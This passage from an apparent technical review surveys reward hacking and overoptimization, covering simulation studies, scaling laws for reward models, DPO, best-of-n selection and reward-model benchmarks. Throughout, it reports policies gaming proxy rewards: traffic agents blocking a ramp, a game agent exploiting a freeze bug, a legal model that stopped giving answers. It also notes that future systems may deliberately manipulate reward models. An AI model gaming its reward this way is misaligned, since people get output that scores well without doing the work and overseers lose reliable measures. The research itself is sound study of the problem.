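Without a penalty, every proxy led to a worse result than the base policy, which is how Laidlaw and colleagues define reward hacking. In the traffic simulation, the loss was about 25 times the base policy's. The same proxies were useful when training also penalized distance from the base policy. The best penalized run achieved about 85 percent of the improvement from training on the true reward in the traffic and insulin simulations, but only 21 percent in the pandemic simulation. The robot trained on the proxy with the penalty did better than the one trained on the true reward, so the last column shows what the training method found, not the best possible result.

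The kind of penalty made a large difference. The best runs penalized changes in the occupancy measure, which records the situations a policy gets into as well as its actions. Three of the four best runs used the chi-squared divergence that Laidlaw and colleagues derived from their bound. In the pandemic simulation, a KL version of the occupancy penalty did slightly better (−10.24 against −10.68). The usual KL penalty on action choices gave −12.20 in the pandemic simulation and −73.4 in the insulin simulation, the latter hardly different from the base policy. Small changes in action add up in the insulin simulation, where giving slightly less insulin at each step eventually takes glucose far out of range.

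These results are for the best penalty weight, which Laidlaw and colleagues found by comparing true rewards. A designer who doesn't know the true reward can't do that, and a poorly chosen weight can make the true reward much worse. In traffic, half the best weight gave a good median of −1.35, but the standard deviation across runs was 30, so some runs still failed badly. With a quarter of the best weight, the median was −54. Too much weight can also do harm. In insulin, five times the best weight gave −113, well below the base policy.

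According to the theory, the weight should be √(1 − ρ²) times the proxy's standard deviation, where ρ is the correlation. In the traffic, insulin and tomato simulations, the best of the weights tested was 0.2 standard deviations, which is what the formula gives for a correlation of 0.98. For a correlation of 0.5 it gives 0.87, close to the weight of 1 that did harm in the insulin simulation. The formula protects against the worst true objective with a given correlation, and the ones in these simulations were evidently not the worst.

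Besides their max-min method, Liu and colleagues tried training on an ensemble of reward functions, but found that the ensemble alone did not effectively prevent reward hacking.

### More capable policies

Pan and colleagues tested whether a more capable optimizer does more harm with the same proxy. They built nine proxies across the traffic, pandemic and insulin simulators and the Atari game Riverraid, then trained neural networks whose sizes varied by a factor of 100 to 10,000, depending on the environment. With five of the nine proxies, true reward fell as capability increased.

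In four of those five, the fall was sudden. Small networks in the traffic simulator learned to merge onto the highway, slowing the other cars a little. Networks above a certain size learned to stop on the ramp instead, and proxy reward jumped while true reward collapsed. Results from smaller networks gave little warning because their behavior was qualitatively different. Pan and colleagues conclude that extrapolating from visible trends can't catch every case of reward hacking.

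With the other four proxies, larger networks did not lower the true reward. Three of these proxies gave too little weight to part of the true reward: acceleration in traffic, health in the pandemic and smooth movement in Riverraid. Longer training on the Riverraid proxy did eventually lower the true reward. The fourth proxy, also in Riverraid, rewarded the plane for surviving as long as possible while shooting as little as possible, while the true reward was the game's own score. Larger networks flew better, survived longer and collected more points for passing checkpoints, so both rewards rose. However, some agents found a bug that froze the plane at the start of the level, which earned them a high proxy reward for doing nothing.

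Two studies used an insulin simulator with the roles of health and cost reversed. Pan and colleagues used health risk as the proxy and the cost of treatment as the true reward, taking the view of a patient with little money. Larger networks reduced the risk of dangerously low glucose but used more insulin, and at $0.32 per unit of insulin and $1,350 per emergency visit, their treatment cost more overall. Laidlaw and colleagues made health the true reward and used a proxy that favored saving money. Optimizing the proxy failed in both studies, though neither objective has a strange defect. The two objectives conflict once the easy improvements run out, as in the earlier model where the proxy leaves out a feature that people care about.

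Pan and colleagues also checked whether their proxies failed simply because they were poor. They took policies from early and late in training and calculated the correlation between proxy and true reward over 30 complete runs of each. Reward hacking occurred despite a strongly positive correlation in most cases. The correlation was lower for the fully trained policies, but still high. It was somewhat informative about reward hacking, since the most highly correlated pairs showed none and the negatively correlated pairs showed the most.

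The one environment with a negative correlation was the merging task with average speed as the proxy. Laidlaw and colleagues report a clear positive correlation for the same task, but they compared individual moments of human-like driving, whereas Pan and colleagues compared whole runs of policies that were already training on the proxy. Someone who tested the proxy only on ordinary traffic would therefore have seen a positive correlation and approved the proxy.

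Comparing a new policy with a trusted one might reveal the problem without any knowledge of the true reward. Pan and colleagues tried this with detectors that measure how differently two policies act in the same situations. A detector's score is the probability that it rates a randomly chosen bad policy as more anomalous than a randomly chosen acceptable one, so guessing gives 50 percent. Each detector scored below 60 percent on at least one task. On the merging task with the speed proxy, detectors that used the average difference in actions scored only 53 to 55 percent, depending on the measure of difference.

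### How often true reward falls in random environments

In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues (2024) generated their proxies at random, whereas researchers chose all the proxies above by hand. They used small environments with up to about a thousand states, including grids, grids with a cliff that the agent can fall off, branching trees and environments with random transitions. In each environment, they drew two random reward functions. The first served as the true reward, and ten blends of the two served as proxies, ranging from nearly perfect to almost unrelated. They then increased the optimization pressure step by step, calculating the policy at each level directly instead of training a neural network.

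True reward rose and then fell in 19.3 percent of 30,400 cases. This counts falls of any size, and most were small. In follow-up experiments, the average fall, including cases with none, was less than 3 percent of the difference between the worst and best possible policies. A fall from the peak also doesn't mean that the final policy was worse than the starting one, so few of these cases would count as catastrophic under the stricter definitions.

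Proxies further from the true reward caused larger falls, and their peaks came earlier. But distance explained only about 8 percent of the variation in the size of the fall, even though Karwowski and colleagues measured it with complete knowledge of both rewards and the environment. Falls were slightly larger for agents that gave more weight to the distant future, while the number of states made no clear difference. The paper calls the effect of the number of available actions surprisingly significant, but reports a correlation of only −0.06.

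### Why the path turns against the true objective

Karwowski and colleagues' explanation uses the same space as the hackability proof, in which each policy is a point and each reward function is a direction. The points fill a solid with flat faces, whose corners are policies that never act at random. An angle θ separates the proxy's direction from the true reward's.

Suppose that θ is less than 90 degrees and that the first policy lies inside the solid. The quickest way to raise the proxy is to move straight in its direction, which also raises the true reward. Eventually the path reaches a face and turns to run along it. The proxy still rises, but more slowly, because the path now makes an angle φ with the proxy's direction. If the true reward's direction lies on the other side of the proxy's direction from the path, the path makes an angle of θ + φ with it. The true reward falls if this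 sum is more than 90 degrees.

When the angle θ between the proxy and the true reward is 30 degrees, a path at 50 degrees to the proxy gains 0.64 units of proxy reward per unit of distance. Its angle to the true reward is at most 80 degrees, so it also gains at least 0.17 units of true reward. A path at 70 degrees to the proxy gains 0.34 units of proxy reward but may lose up to 0.17 units of true reward. The path turns each time it meets another face, and φ never gets smaller. Falls in true reward therefore become more likely as optimization continues, and are more likely for proxies at a wider angle to the true reward.

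This mechanism requires only limits on what policies can do, like the fixed budget in the two-feature example, and can occur without heavy-tailed errors or an undiscovered exploit. It also explains why the proxy's distance from the true reward predicts so little. Whether the true reward falls depends on which faces the path meets and on which side of the proxy the true reward lies, and the angle between the two rewards determines neither.

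### Stopping early and what it costs

The geometry leads to a rule for when to stop. Training should end as soon as

(gain in proxy reward) / (distance moved) < sin θ · (length of the proxy's direction).

The right-hand side is sin θ times the fastest possible rate of gain. For θ = 30 degrees, training stops when the proxy is rising at less than half that rate. Karwowski and colleagues prove that the next step would reduce at least one possible true reward within θ of the proxy when the rate is below this threshold, and would reduce none of them when it is above. As long as the rate of gain only declines during training, no other stopping point on the path gives a better worst-case result across those true rewards.

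The rule is closely related to the chi-squared penalty. Both methods accept a gain in proxy reward only if it is large compared with the distance the policy has moved, though they measure distance differently. The cosine of θ acts as a correlation ρ between the two rewards, so sin θ equals √(1 − ρ²), the same factor that sets the recommended penalty weight. At ρ = 0.9, the rule's threshold is 44 percent of the fastest rate, and at ρ = 0.99 it is 14 percent.

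Early stopping prevented a fall in true reward in every test, but it also gave up a lot of true reward that further training would have gained. The average loss was 10 percent in the random environments, about 20 percent in trees, 30 percent in ordinary grids and 44 percent in grids with a cliff. The median loss in the random environments was only about 0.1 percent, but some runs in every type of environment lost nearly everything.

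In most runs, true reward would not have fallen, but the rule stops many of them anyway because it has to allow for every true reward within the angle. Even in runs where true reward would have fallen, stopping early often gave up more true reward than it saved. The line that Karwowski and colleagues fitted to those runs implies that early stopping breaks even only when the fall is about 21 percent of the full range of true reward. They recommend the method mainly for cases where avoiding a fall is essential.

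The rule also requires an upper limit on θ, which a designer would have to estimate from the training data or from expert judgments of some policies. If the estimate is too low, the fall can be as large as with unrestricted training. Karwowski and colleagues suggest instead using the threshold as a signal to collect more information about the true reward before continuing training. They prove that this method eventually reaches the best policy if the information becomes accurate enough, but they haven't tested it in a realistic setting.

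### How the choice of proxies affects the results

None of these experiments gives a failure rate that applies to real proxies. Laidlaw and colleagues chose environments where earlier work had found reward hacking, and they adjusted the training settings so that it would occur without a penalty. This is a sensible way to test a remedy, but their four failures out of four don't measure how common failure is. Pan and colleagues built their nine proxies to study misspecification, so five out of nine isn't a natural rate either. The 19.3 percent figure from Karwowski and colleagues doesn't rely on anyone picking bad proxies, but it depends on how they blended random rewards, and an engineer's proxy is neither random nor a blend that contains the true reward.

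The simulations are better evidence about mechanisms. The traffic result shows that a proxy can pass a reasonable test on human driving and still reward a policy that traps cars on a ramp, and that training can produce this policy without being steered toward it. The penalized runs show that the same proxy can be worth optimizing if the policy stays near familiar behavior. Researchers could establish this only because they could calculate the true reward.

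The true rewards in these simulators are also short formulas, and the designers usually knew which term the proxy left out or measured badly. A learned reward model has errors that nobody designed, and these simulators can't show whether such errors are concentrated among its highest scores.

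## Language-model experiments with a stand-in for the truth

To find where a learned reward model goes wrong, researchers need the true value of many outputs, including rare ones with extreme scores. Human judgments are too expensive for this. The effects are often small, so measuring a single point on a curve can take many labels.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, avoided the cost by letting another reward model play the part of the humans. Several later studies copied their design, which has four steps:

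1. Choose a large reward model as the gold model. Its scores count as true value by definition.
2. Have the base policy write pairs of responses, and have the gold model label the better one in each pair.
3. Train smaller reward models, the proxies, on these labels.
4. Optimize a policy against one of the proxies, and let the gold model score the results.

Gao and colleagues' gold model had 6 billion parameters and came from InstructGPT, an OpenAI project that trained GPT-3 models to follow instructions. The proxies ranged from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, and the policy usually had 1.2 billion. The gold model labeled 100,000 pairs of responses, of which 10,000 served as a test set. The labels contained no noise, because the response with the higher gold score was always labeled as better. The researchers shifted all scores so that the base policy averaged 0, and scaled the gold scores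 to a standard deviation of 1.

One of their prompts was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Of 10 responses, the one a small proxy scored highest was "A sponge", which had a gold score of 0.48. Of 100 responses, it was a sentence about tornadoes. Its proxy score was 0.90, compared with 0.23 for the sponge, but its gold score was −0.34. On a single prompt, the gold score fluctuates as the number of responses grows, but the average over many prompts follows a smooth curve.

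### The fitted curves

Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the base policy. Gao and colleagues found that the average gold score is close to

- best-of-n: d · (a − b·d)
- reinforcement learning: d · (a − b·log d)

The coefficient a sets how quickly the gold score rises at first, and b sets how strongly it bends downward. Both depend on the method and the proxy.

Gao and colleagues found these formulas by trial and error, but the one for best-of-n also predicted new results well. They chose it using data up to n = 1,000, or about 6 nats, then tested it up to n = 60,000, or about 10 nats. The formula for reinforcement learning has an infinite slope at d = 0, so it can't hold for very small changes. The alternatives they tried either extrapolated worse or needed an extra coefficient.

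Suppose a = 0.8 and b = 0.2 for best-of-n (round numbers for illustration, not fitted values). The slope of the curve is a − 2b·d, which is zero at d = a/(2b) = 2. The peak comes at 4 nats, or about n = 148, with a height of a²/(4b) = 0.8 standard deviations. At 10 nats, the gold score is down to 0.53. It returns to the base level at d = 4, or 16 nats, which would take about 24 million draws. If b were half as large, the peak would be twice as high and would come at 16 nats, so a moderately more robust proxy could raise the best n from about 148 to about 24 million.

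| | Best-of-n | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Distance d at the peak | a/(2b) | e^(a/b − 1) |
| Gold score at the peak | a²/(4b) | b · e^(a/b − 1) |
| KL at which the gain is gone | 4 times the KL at the peak | 7.4 times the KL at the peak |

With OpenAI's figure of about 10 nats for the peak in reinforcement learning, the gain would thus be completely lost at about 74 nats, if the formula still held that far out. Neither formula can hold indefinitely, because both eventually fall without limit. Best-of-n only returns outputs that the base policy can produce, so its gold score must settle at that of the outputs with the highest proxy scores.

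Reinforcement learning needed far more KL than best-of-n, both to reach its peak gold score and to decline from it. Each training step starts from the policy that the last step produced, and KL grows roughly with the square of the number of steps. The two methods look more alike when the gold score is plotted against the proxy score. On that plot, reinforcement learning gains less at first but reaches a higher peak. Gao and colleagues conclude that KL is a good measure of optimization pressure within one method but a poor one for comparing methods.

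### What moves the peak

Larger proxies were more robust to optimization. For proxies trained on 90,000 comparisons, b fell smoothly as the number of parameters grew, following a roughly logarithmic trend. In reinforcement learning, a was almost the same at every size, so a larger proxy hardly changed the early gains but delayed the downturn. These trends were regular enough to predict the peak gold score for a given proxy size.

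The effect of the amount of training data was less regular. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Beyond that, more data raised the gold scores and reduced overoptimization, but a and b followed no clean trend. Training on four times as many different comparisons helped substantially, but training on the same comparisons four times didn't help.

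Gao and colleagues also suspected that two proxies with the same test loss would be equally robust, whatever their size and training data. The gold scores at n = 1,000 gave this some weak support. Test loss is an average over ordinary outputs, so in this case an average gave some information about how proxies would hold up under strong optimization. But these proxies had the same architecture and learned from the same kind of labels, so they may have differed mainly in how much they had learned. The result is little help in comparing reward models with different kinds of error.

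The larger policy did not overoptimize more. The 6-billion-parameter policy gained less than the 1.2-billion-parameter one because it started with a higher gold score, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was nearly identical. Pan and colleagues had found sudden failures as their policies became more capable, and two policy sizes are too few to rule out such failures in language models.

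Runs with different KL penalties followed the same curve of gold score against KL, and a stronger penalty only made the policy stop earlier along it. At a given KL, policies trained with a penalty had higher proxy scores but not higher gold scores, so Gao and colleagues left the penalty out of their other experiments. They warn that this result may depend on their training settings. Their training algorithm also limits how far each update can move from a recent version of the policy, which slows the growth of KL even without a penalty. Stopping early can also prevent harm, so the finding is compatible with the control simulations, where a penalty turned harmful proxies into useful ones.

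Collecting fresh labels during training should help more. Suppose that training covers a total distance d in k equal rounds, with a new reward model for each. If every round follows the same formula and the distances add up, each contributes (d/k) · (a − b·log(d/k)), and the total is

d · (a − b·log d + b·log k).

The extra gain is b·d·log k. Taken literally, this would multiply the highest achievable gold score by k, so the assumptions must fail for large k. Gao and colleagues did not test the formula.

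"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" attributes the eventual fall in the gold score mainly to what Manheim and Garrabrant call extremal Goodhart, in which optimization produces responses unlike those the proxy learned from. It argues that if the proxy's errors were independent and normal, the gold score would have risen steadily with the proxy score, which it didn't. But independent errors with heavy tails can also make the gold score rise and then fall, so the shape of the curve can't identify the cause.

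### Overoptimization without a reward model

Many developers now skip the separate reward model. In direct preference optimization, or DPO, the policy learns from the comparisons themselves. The method relies on the exact solution of the KL-penalized objective, in which each output's base probability is multiplied by e^(βS). Solving for the score gives

S = (1/β) · log(π/π₀) + a constant for each prompt.

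Putting this into the Bradley–Terry formula cancels the constant and leaves a loss that depends only on how much more or less likely the policy makes each response. The policy therefore contains an implicit reward model, and there is no separate proxy to exploit.

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) still found overoptimization in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*. They trained open models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on 92,000 comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts. They used DPO and two related methods with different loss functions, IPO and SLiC, and ran each method at seven penalty strengths. As a stand-in for the truth, they used OpenAI's GPT-4 to judge whether a model's summary was better than the one in the dataset.

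With all three methods, the share of wins rose and then fell as KL increased. The smallest model's share fell almost at once, while the largest model's showed little or no decline under IPO. With weak penalties, the largest model often did best after only a quarter of a pass through the data. Correcting for summary length changed the tradeoff between KL and wins but did not prevent the decline.

The reinforcement-learning formula from Gao and colleagues fitted these results with half the error of a quadratic in KL. A quadratic in d, the form of the best-of-n formula, fitted about as well as the reinforcement-learning formula, so neither of the two original formulas fits clearly better.

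Among models of the same size, Rafailov and colleagues found no discernible relationship between how accurately the implicit reward model ranked test comparisons and how often the policy's summaries won. The training loss didn't predict the win rate either.

These methods can go wrong in this way even though they never score new outputs during training. Rafailov and colleagues' explanation is that the loss does not fully determine the policy. Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, and the base policy gives the first two equal probability. One annotator prefers the first to the second, another prefers the second to the first, and nobody judges the third. The loss is lowest whenever the policy gives the first two equal probability, so a policy that splits all its probability evenly between them has the same loss as one that gives almost all of it to the third and splits the rest evenly.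 Real comparisons cover a tiny fraction of the possible responses, so many such policies minimize the loss. In a toy decision tree with a single preference pair, all three methods moved substantial probability to paths that were not in the data.

### How much optimization the data can support

Gao and colleagues could not find a clean rule for how the curve depends on the amount of preference data. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* derives one from a simple model. Every possible response has an independent, normally distributed gold score with standard deviation σ, and any given response is relevant to a prompt with probability p. A policy that learns from M comparisons and stays within K nats of the base policy can improve the average gold score by at most

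σ · √(2 · min(K, log(1 + 2pM))).

This formula comes from two separate limits. For the KL limit, a standard inequality implies that the gain is at most K/t + tσ²/2 for any t > 0. Minimizing this bound over t gives σ·√(2K), which is linear in d, like the first part of the curves from Gao and colleagues.

The other limit comes from the data. M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses and give no information about any others, so the expected value of any other response is the average. About 2pM of the compared responses are relevant to a given prompt. Even a policy that always found the best of these would gain only about σ·√(2·log(2pM)), because the maximum of many normal draws grows very slowly with the number of draws.

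The bound is nearly attainable. Comparing every pair among √(2M) responses takes about M comparisons and gives their complete ranking. Picking the highest-ranked relevant response achieves at least 1/√2 of the bound when K and the amount of relevant data are large. This still holds with noisy labels, because each response is in many comparisons and the noise averages out.

In practice, the KL budget should be about log(pM). With M = 300,000 comparisons and p = 0.01, the budget is 8 nats, and a hundred times as much data would raise it to 12.6. The possible gain also grows slowly with more data. If every response is relevant, going from 1,000 comparisons to a million raises the upper bound on the gain by only 38 percent.

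The bound levels off at high KL, whereas the curves from Gao and colleagues turn down. The bound levels off because the proxy in the construction gives each response its expected gold score in light of the comparisons. Any increase in expected proxy score therefore raises the expected gold score equally, so extra optimization eventually stops raising the expected gold score but never lowers it. Trained reward models have no such guarantee, since they can give very high scores to responses unlike any in their training data. The theorem limits how much a policy can gain from the data, but it doesn't predict how much the policy will lose from over-optimization.

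*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* used a much larger gold model, with 70 billion parameters, and proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. A fixed language model wrote 600 responses to each of 1,000 prompts from a public collection of chatbot conversations, enough for 300,000 comparisons. Training sets ranged from 600 comparisons to all 300,000. Each proxy then ranked 8,192 new responses to each of 128 new prompts. The peak was the highest average gold score for any n tested.

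For the smallest proxy, a linear fit in √(log M) explained 99.2 percent of the variation in peak gold score, compared with 80 percent for a linear fit in √M and 57 percent for one in M. The √(log M) fits for the larger proxies were nearly as good. When noise in the gold model's preferences reversed a third of the labels, these fits still explained about 95 or 96 percent.

The evidence for the square root itself is weaker. A linear function of log M explained 99.0 percent of the variation for the smallest proxy, and when the labels were noisy, it explained slightly more than √(log M) did. Between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, log M only rises from 6.4 to 12.6, and the two functions are almost indistinguishable over that short range. Statistical tests favored the square root for the two larger proxies with noiseless labels. All the fits support the broader conclusion that returns to more data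 diminish very quickly.

The experiments also differ from the theory because all their test responses belonged to new prompts, so any gain came from the proxy's ability to generalize. In the theory, a policy learns nothing about a response that is missing from the comparisons, and generalization is represented only through p, which nobody has measured. The experiments also did not train a policy or test the recommended KL budget. They used best-of-n and an exponential reweighting of sampled responses, and they chose the best setting by looking at gold scores, which a developer with only a proxy could not do.

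### Other shapes the curve can take

Khalaf and colleagues describe four ways the true value of best-of-n can change as n grows: it can improve steadily, improve and then decline, decline and then improve (which they call "reward grokking"), or decline from the start. The eventual direction depends on Q(u), the average true value at score quantile u. More draws eventually lower the true value if Q slopes downward at the very top quantiles, and raise it if Q slopes upward there.

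Khalaf and colleagues present their theorem as proof that no other shapes exist, but it needs an extra condition. Suppose that

Q(u) = u − u¹⁰ + u¹⁰⁰.

The expected true value of best-of-n is then n/(n + 1) − n/(n + 10) + n/(n + 100). It rises from 0.42 at n = 1 to 0.55 at n = 4, falls to 0.45 at n = 26, and then climbs toward 1. The published proof applies a theorem about a fixed function to a function that changes with n. The list of four is complete if Q changes direction at most once between the lowest and highest scores, but confirming that for a real proxy requires true values. A tester who sees a decline or steady improvement therefore can't be sure it will continue.

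Khalaf and colleagues also tested a way to stay near the peak. Soft best-of-n draws n outputs and picks one at random with probability proportional to e^(λS), where S is the output's proxy score, so a small λ gives less weight to the highest scores. For an artificial test, they took 60,000 responses to one prompt and reversed the relationship between proxy and true scores in the top 5 percent. At about n = 50, ordinary best-of-n has a 92 percent chance of picking from that top 5 percent. From that n upward, soft best-of-n with the best choice of λ gave about 10 percent more true value than ordinary best-of-n.

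They then repeated the gold-model design with proxies of only 44 million parameters, trained on 10,000 to 80,000 comparisons. When the gold score rose and then fell, tuning either n or λ recovered the peak. For a proxy that disagrees with the gold model throughout, the best setting is no selection. Their tuning method needs a sample of true scores to find the peak, but only once.

### Combining several reward models

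An ensemble is a group of reward models, usually trained on the same comparisons from different random starting points. The system can optimize their average score or their lowest score. Using the lowest score means an output must score well on every model. An ensemble helps when its members make different mistakes, because a response that exploits one is unlikely to score highly on the rest.

Averaging models can't remove the errors they share. If half of the error variance is common to all of them and half is independent, the average of five models has 60 percent of the error variance of a single model, and adding more models can't bring it below 50 percent. Models trained on the same labels are likely to share some errors, such as a preference for long answers learned from the labels.

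*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* cites Coste and colleagues and Eisenstein and colleagues as evidence that ensembles can reduce overoptimization. But Eisenstein and colleagues state in their title that ensembles do not eliminate reward hacking. Khalaf and colleagues also describe the success of such methods as varied, and note that they require more computation.

### A legal-reasoning run with an answer key

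Some tasks have answers that researchers can check without a gold model. In *Better Call Reward*, Sahoo and Shenk (2026) trained Qwen3-8B, an open language model with 8 billion parameters, on 16 sets of yes-or-no legal questions. Their proxy rewarded legal citations, legal jargon and length, and ignored the answer. It measured each feature in standard deviations from the original model's average, then applied weights of 1, 0.7 and 0.3, respectively.

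The proxy reward rose from about −0.5 to 1.7 during training. The running correlation between the proxy and correctness stayed near zero and ended at −0.02. On 320 held-out questions, accuracy fell by 0.43.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers, out of all questions | 50.0% | 7.2% |
| Responses that gave a final answer | 90.0% | 10.9% |
| Correct answers, out of those given | 55.6% | 65.7% |
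| Average length in words | 107 | 193 |
| Average number of citations | 0.06 | 0.61 |

The fall came entirely from missing answers. The instructions told the model to put its answer at the end, and responses were limited to 256 tokens (word fragments). The proxy rewarded longer responses up to about 308 words, which was more than would fit, and by the second half of training the average response was 250 tokens long. The model may have learned to avoid answering, or it may have reached the limit before it could answer. Sahoo and Shenk can't tell which, but say a test with a higher limit would settle it. Only about 35 answers remained, too few to judge accuracy reliably. The results also come from a single training run.

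This run shows that a proxy unrelated to the truth can do serious damage when the behavior it rewards uses up something the task needs, in this case space for the answer. It isn't an example of a good proxy failing, because the proxy had almost no correlation with correctness during training.

The choice of measure mattered even with an answer key. During training, Sahoo and Shenk logged a correctness score of +1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for no answer. A model that guesses at random and a model that never answers both average 0. The percentages in the table imply that the score fell only from 0.10 to about 0.03, while the share of questions answered correctly collapsed.

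### What a gold model cannot stand in for

Experiments with a gold model measure how far a proxy departs from the labels it was trained on, but not whether those labels match what people want. Gao and colleagues call this the main limitation of their work. In earlier research with human raters, a robotic hand learned to appear to grasp a ball without doing so. A gold model trained on those raters' judgments would have scored the trick as a success. In its post on best-of-n, OpenAI raises the same concern about human preferences and sets it aside.

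The riddle about the sponge shows how this can affect an experiment. Of 30,000 responses, the one with the highest proxy score described a pothole as "a structural vulnerability that allows water to penetrate its cavity". The gold model gave it 0.55 and gave the correct answer, "A sponge", 0.48, so by the experiment's standard, very strong optimization had improved on the correct answer.

Gold-model experiments also miss errors that the gold model and the proxy share. If both overrate confident answers by the same amount, the measured error is zero, however bad those answers are. Shared errors are a real possibility when both models have the same architecture, as they did in the experiments by Gao and colleagues. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) points out that a reward signal based on another model's judgments inherits that model's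 biases. Gold-model experiments may therefore underestimate how much true value is lost. They could also overestimate the loss for current systems, because their proxies are often much smaller than the reward models companies can afford.

The gold model is least reliable under strong optimization, where the experiment most depends on it, because it learned from ordinary responses and strong optimization produces unusual ones. A falling gold score might therefore partly reflect the gold model's own errors, and the score might also stay steady while the responses actually get worse.

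Gold scores also don't correspond to particular levels of harm. A drop of one standard deviation could mean a duller answer or dangerous medical advice, and an average over prompts can be high even when a few responses are terrible. These experiments can show overoptimization, but not whether a policy has crossed a safety threshold of the kind Marklund and colleagues define.

Gao and colleagues used policies that were too weak to manipulate a reward model deliberately. They expected later systems to be able to do this, and warned that their scaling laws might then no longer hold.

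## Benchmark studies of reward-model accuracy

Developers usually choose among reward models by comparing their ranking accuracy on a benchmark, a fixed set of prompts with responses already labeled as better or worse. They rarely run a gold-model experiment. Measuring accuracy takes minutes, far less time than training a policy with each candidate. But accuracy is a useful guide only if more accurate reward models lead to better policies.

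To test this, researchers measure the accuracy of many reward models, use each one to select or train a language model's outputs, and grade the results with a separate measure. They then correlate accuracy with the grades. This correlation is computed across reward models, whereas the ρ of earlier sections is computed across outputs. The correlation across reward models can be high simply because the benchmark identifies the very bad ones, even if it can't rank the good ones.

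*How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) introduced the benchmark Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE) and was an early test of whether a reward model's benchmark results predict how people rate the language models trained with it. One part of PPE uses people's votes between chatbot answers on the public site Chatbot Arena. The other uses correct and incorrect answers to five standard tests of knowledge, math, programming and following instructions. Frick and colleagues used DPO to train the same language model with several different reward models, then let people vote on the resulting models' answers. Accuracy on the human votes in PPE best predicted how people rated the trained models. A reward model's results on its weakest categories of prompts predicted these ratings better than its average results did. Frick and colleagues suggested that training can exploit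 any category in which a reward model is weak. However, DPO learns from a fixed set of responses, so training in this study could not find new responses that a reward model overrates.

### RewardBench 2 and best-of-16

The newer RewardBench 2 has 1,865 prompts, about 70 percent of them unpublished questions from real chatbot users. They cover factual accuracy, precise instructions, math, safety, staying on topic, and questions with several right answers. For the factual part, Malik and colleagues told some models to insert subtle errors in their answers, and kept a label only when two language models agreed on it. The best reward model they tested scored 84.1 overall, but only 66.3 on precise instructions such as "Answer without the letter u".

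Malik and colleagues then tested 113 reward models with best-of-16 sampling. An 8-billion-parameter version of Tulu 3, an open language model, wrote 16 responses to each question from seven standard tests, and each reward model picked one. The reward models' RewardBench 2 scores had a correlation of 0.87 with the average test results of the responses they picked.

The 0.87 correlation depends partly on the choice of Tulu. Malik and colleagues also tried stronger language models, but so many of their 16 responses were correct that the reward model's choice made little difference. The 113 reward models varied widely in quality, which makes a high correlation easier to get. Best-of-16 also applies only mild optimization pressure. By the quantile formula, the top 1 percent of scores determines about 15 percent of the outcome, so defects confined to that region would have little effect on the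 correlation.

### The weaker link to reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning gave different results. Malik and colleagues trained the same Tulu model separately with 17 reward models, using proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, with a KL penalty. They evaluated the resulting policies on nine tests, on which the model had averaged 54.1 before PPO.

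| Reward models | Number | RewardBench 2 score | Best-of-16 result | Result after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matched to the policy | 9 | 49.8–68.5 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
| Matched, but trained on reversed labels | 3 | 6.1–41.4 | 20.8–49.8 | 38.0–56.4 |
| Trained on different prompts | 2 | 65.8–67.1 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |
| Built from a different model | 3 | 69.5–72.6 | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |

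The nine matched reward models differed by almost 19 points on the benchmark, but the policies trained with them differed by only 1.2 points. The best policy scored 60.7 and was trained with the reward model that had the second-lowest benchmark score, 55.5. Across the nine, the correlation with RewardBench 2 scores was 0.71 for best-of-16 and −0.26 for PPO. PPE predicted PPO results no better, with correlations of 0.12 for its human votes and −0.44 for its correct and incorrect answers. These correlations are mostly noise because the policies scored so close together, but they do mean that a developer couldn't have used accuracy to choose among the nine.

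Across all 17 reward models, the correlation between RewardBench 2 scores and PPO results is 0.72. Nearly all of this correlation comes from one reward model trained on reversed labels, which scored 6.1 on the benchmark, far below the 25 expected from guessing. Excluding that model lowers the correlation to 0.21. Excluding all three reward models trained on reversed labels lowers it to −0.72, because the mismatched reward models had high benchmark scores and poor PPO results.

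Of the 17 reward models, the one with the highest benchmark score gave the best result under best-of-16 but almost no improvement under PPO, from 54.1 to 54.5. It was built from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which has the same base model as Tulu but different later training. Changing the strength of the KL penalty didn't remove the problem. Malik and colleagues found that reward models slightly favor responses from their own model family, but the researchers did not establish why a mismatch between reward model and policy does so much damage in training. They recommend that developers apply a high-scoring reward model's recipe to their own policy's model instead of using the finished reward model.

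These results provide little evidence about overoptimization because Malik and colleagues reported, for each reward model, the best policy saved at any point during training, across several training settings. If true value rose and then collapsed, the table would show only the peak. A more accurate reward model may therefore have held up better under longer training without scoring any higher in the table.

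*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tests whether reward models can recognize what a particular user wants. Both responses in each pair are of high general quality, but only one meets that user's criteria. Accuracy on this benchmark also predicted optimization results only weakly, with a rank correlation of 0.26 for best-of-16 and 0.37 for PPO. It was a better predictor than the two earlier personalized benchmarks in the comparison, and Ma and colleagues call it faithful. But they used only six reward models, and a random ordering of six would reach a correlation of at least 0.37 about a quarter of the time. They report confidence intervals for each model's accuracy, which they measured on thousands of pairs, but not for the correlation.

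### Accurate scores that barely vary

One reason for the weak link is that accuracy depends only on the order of the scores, while policy training also depends on their size. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, studied this effect for policy gradient methods, the family of algorithms that includes PPO. In the simplest case, the policy has a separate adjustable weight for each output y, and the output's probability is proportional to the exponential of that weight. Without a KL penalty, training changes the weight at the rate

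π(y) · (S(y) − average score under π).

If every likely output scores close to the average, all these changes are tiny and the policy hardly moves, even if the scores put the outputs in perfect order. Razin and colleagues prove that the time needed to raise expected reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to

(variance of the scores)^(−1/3),

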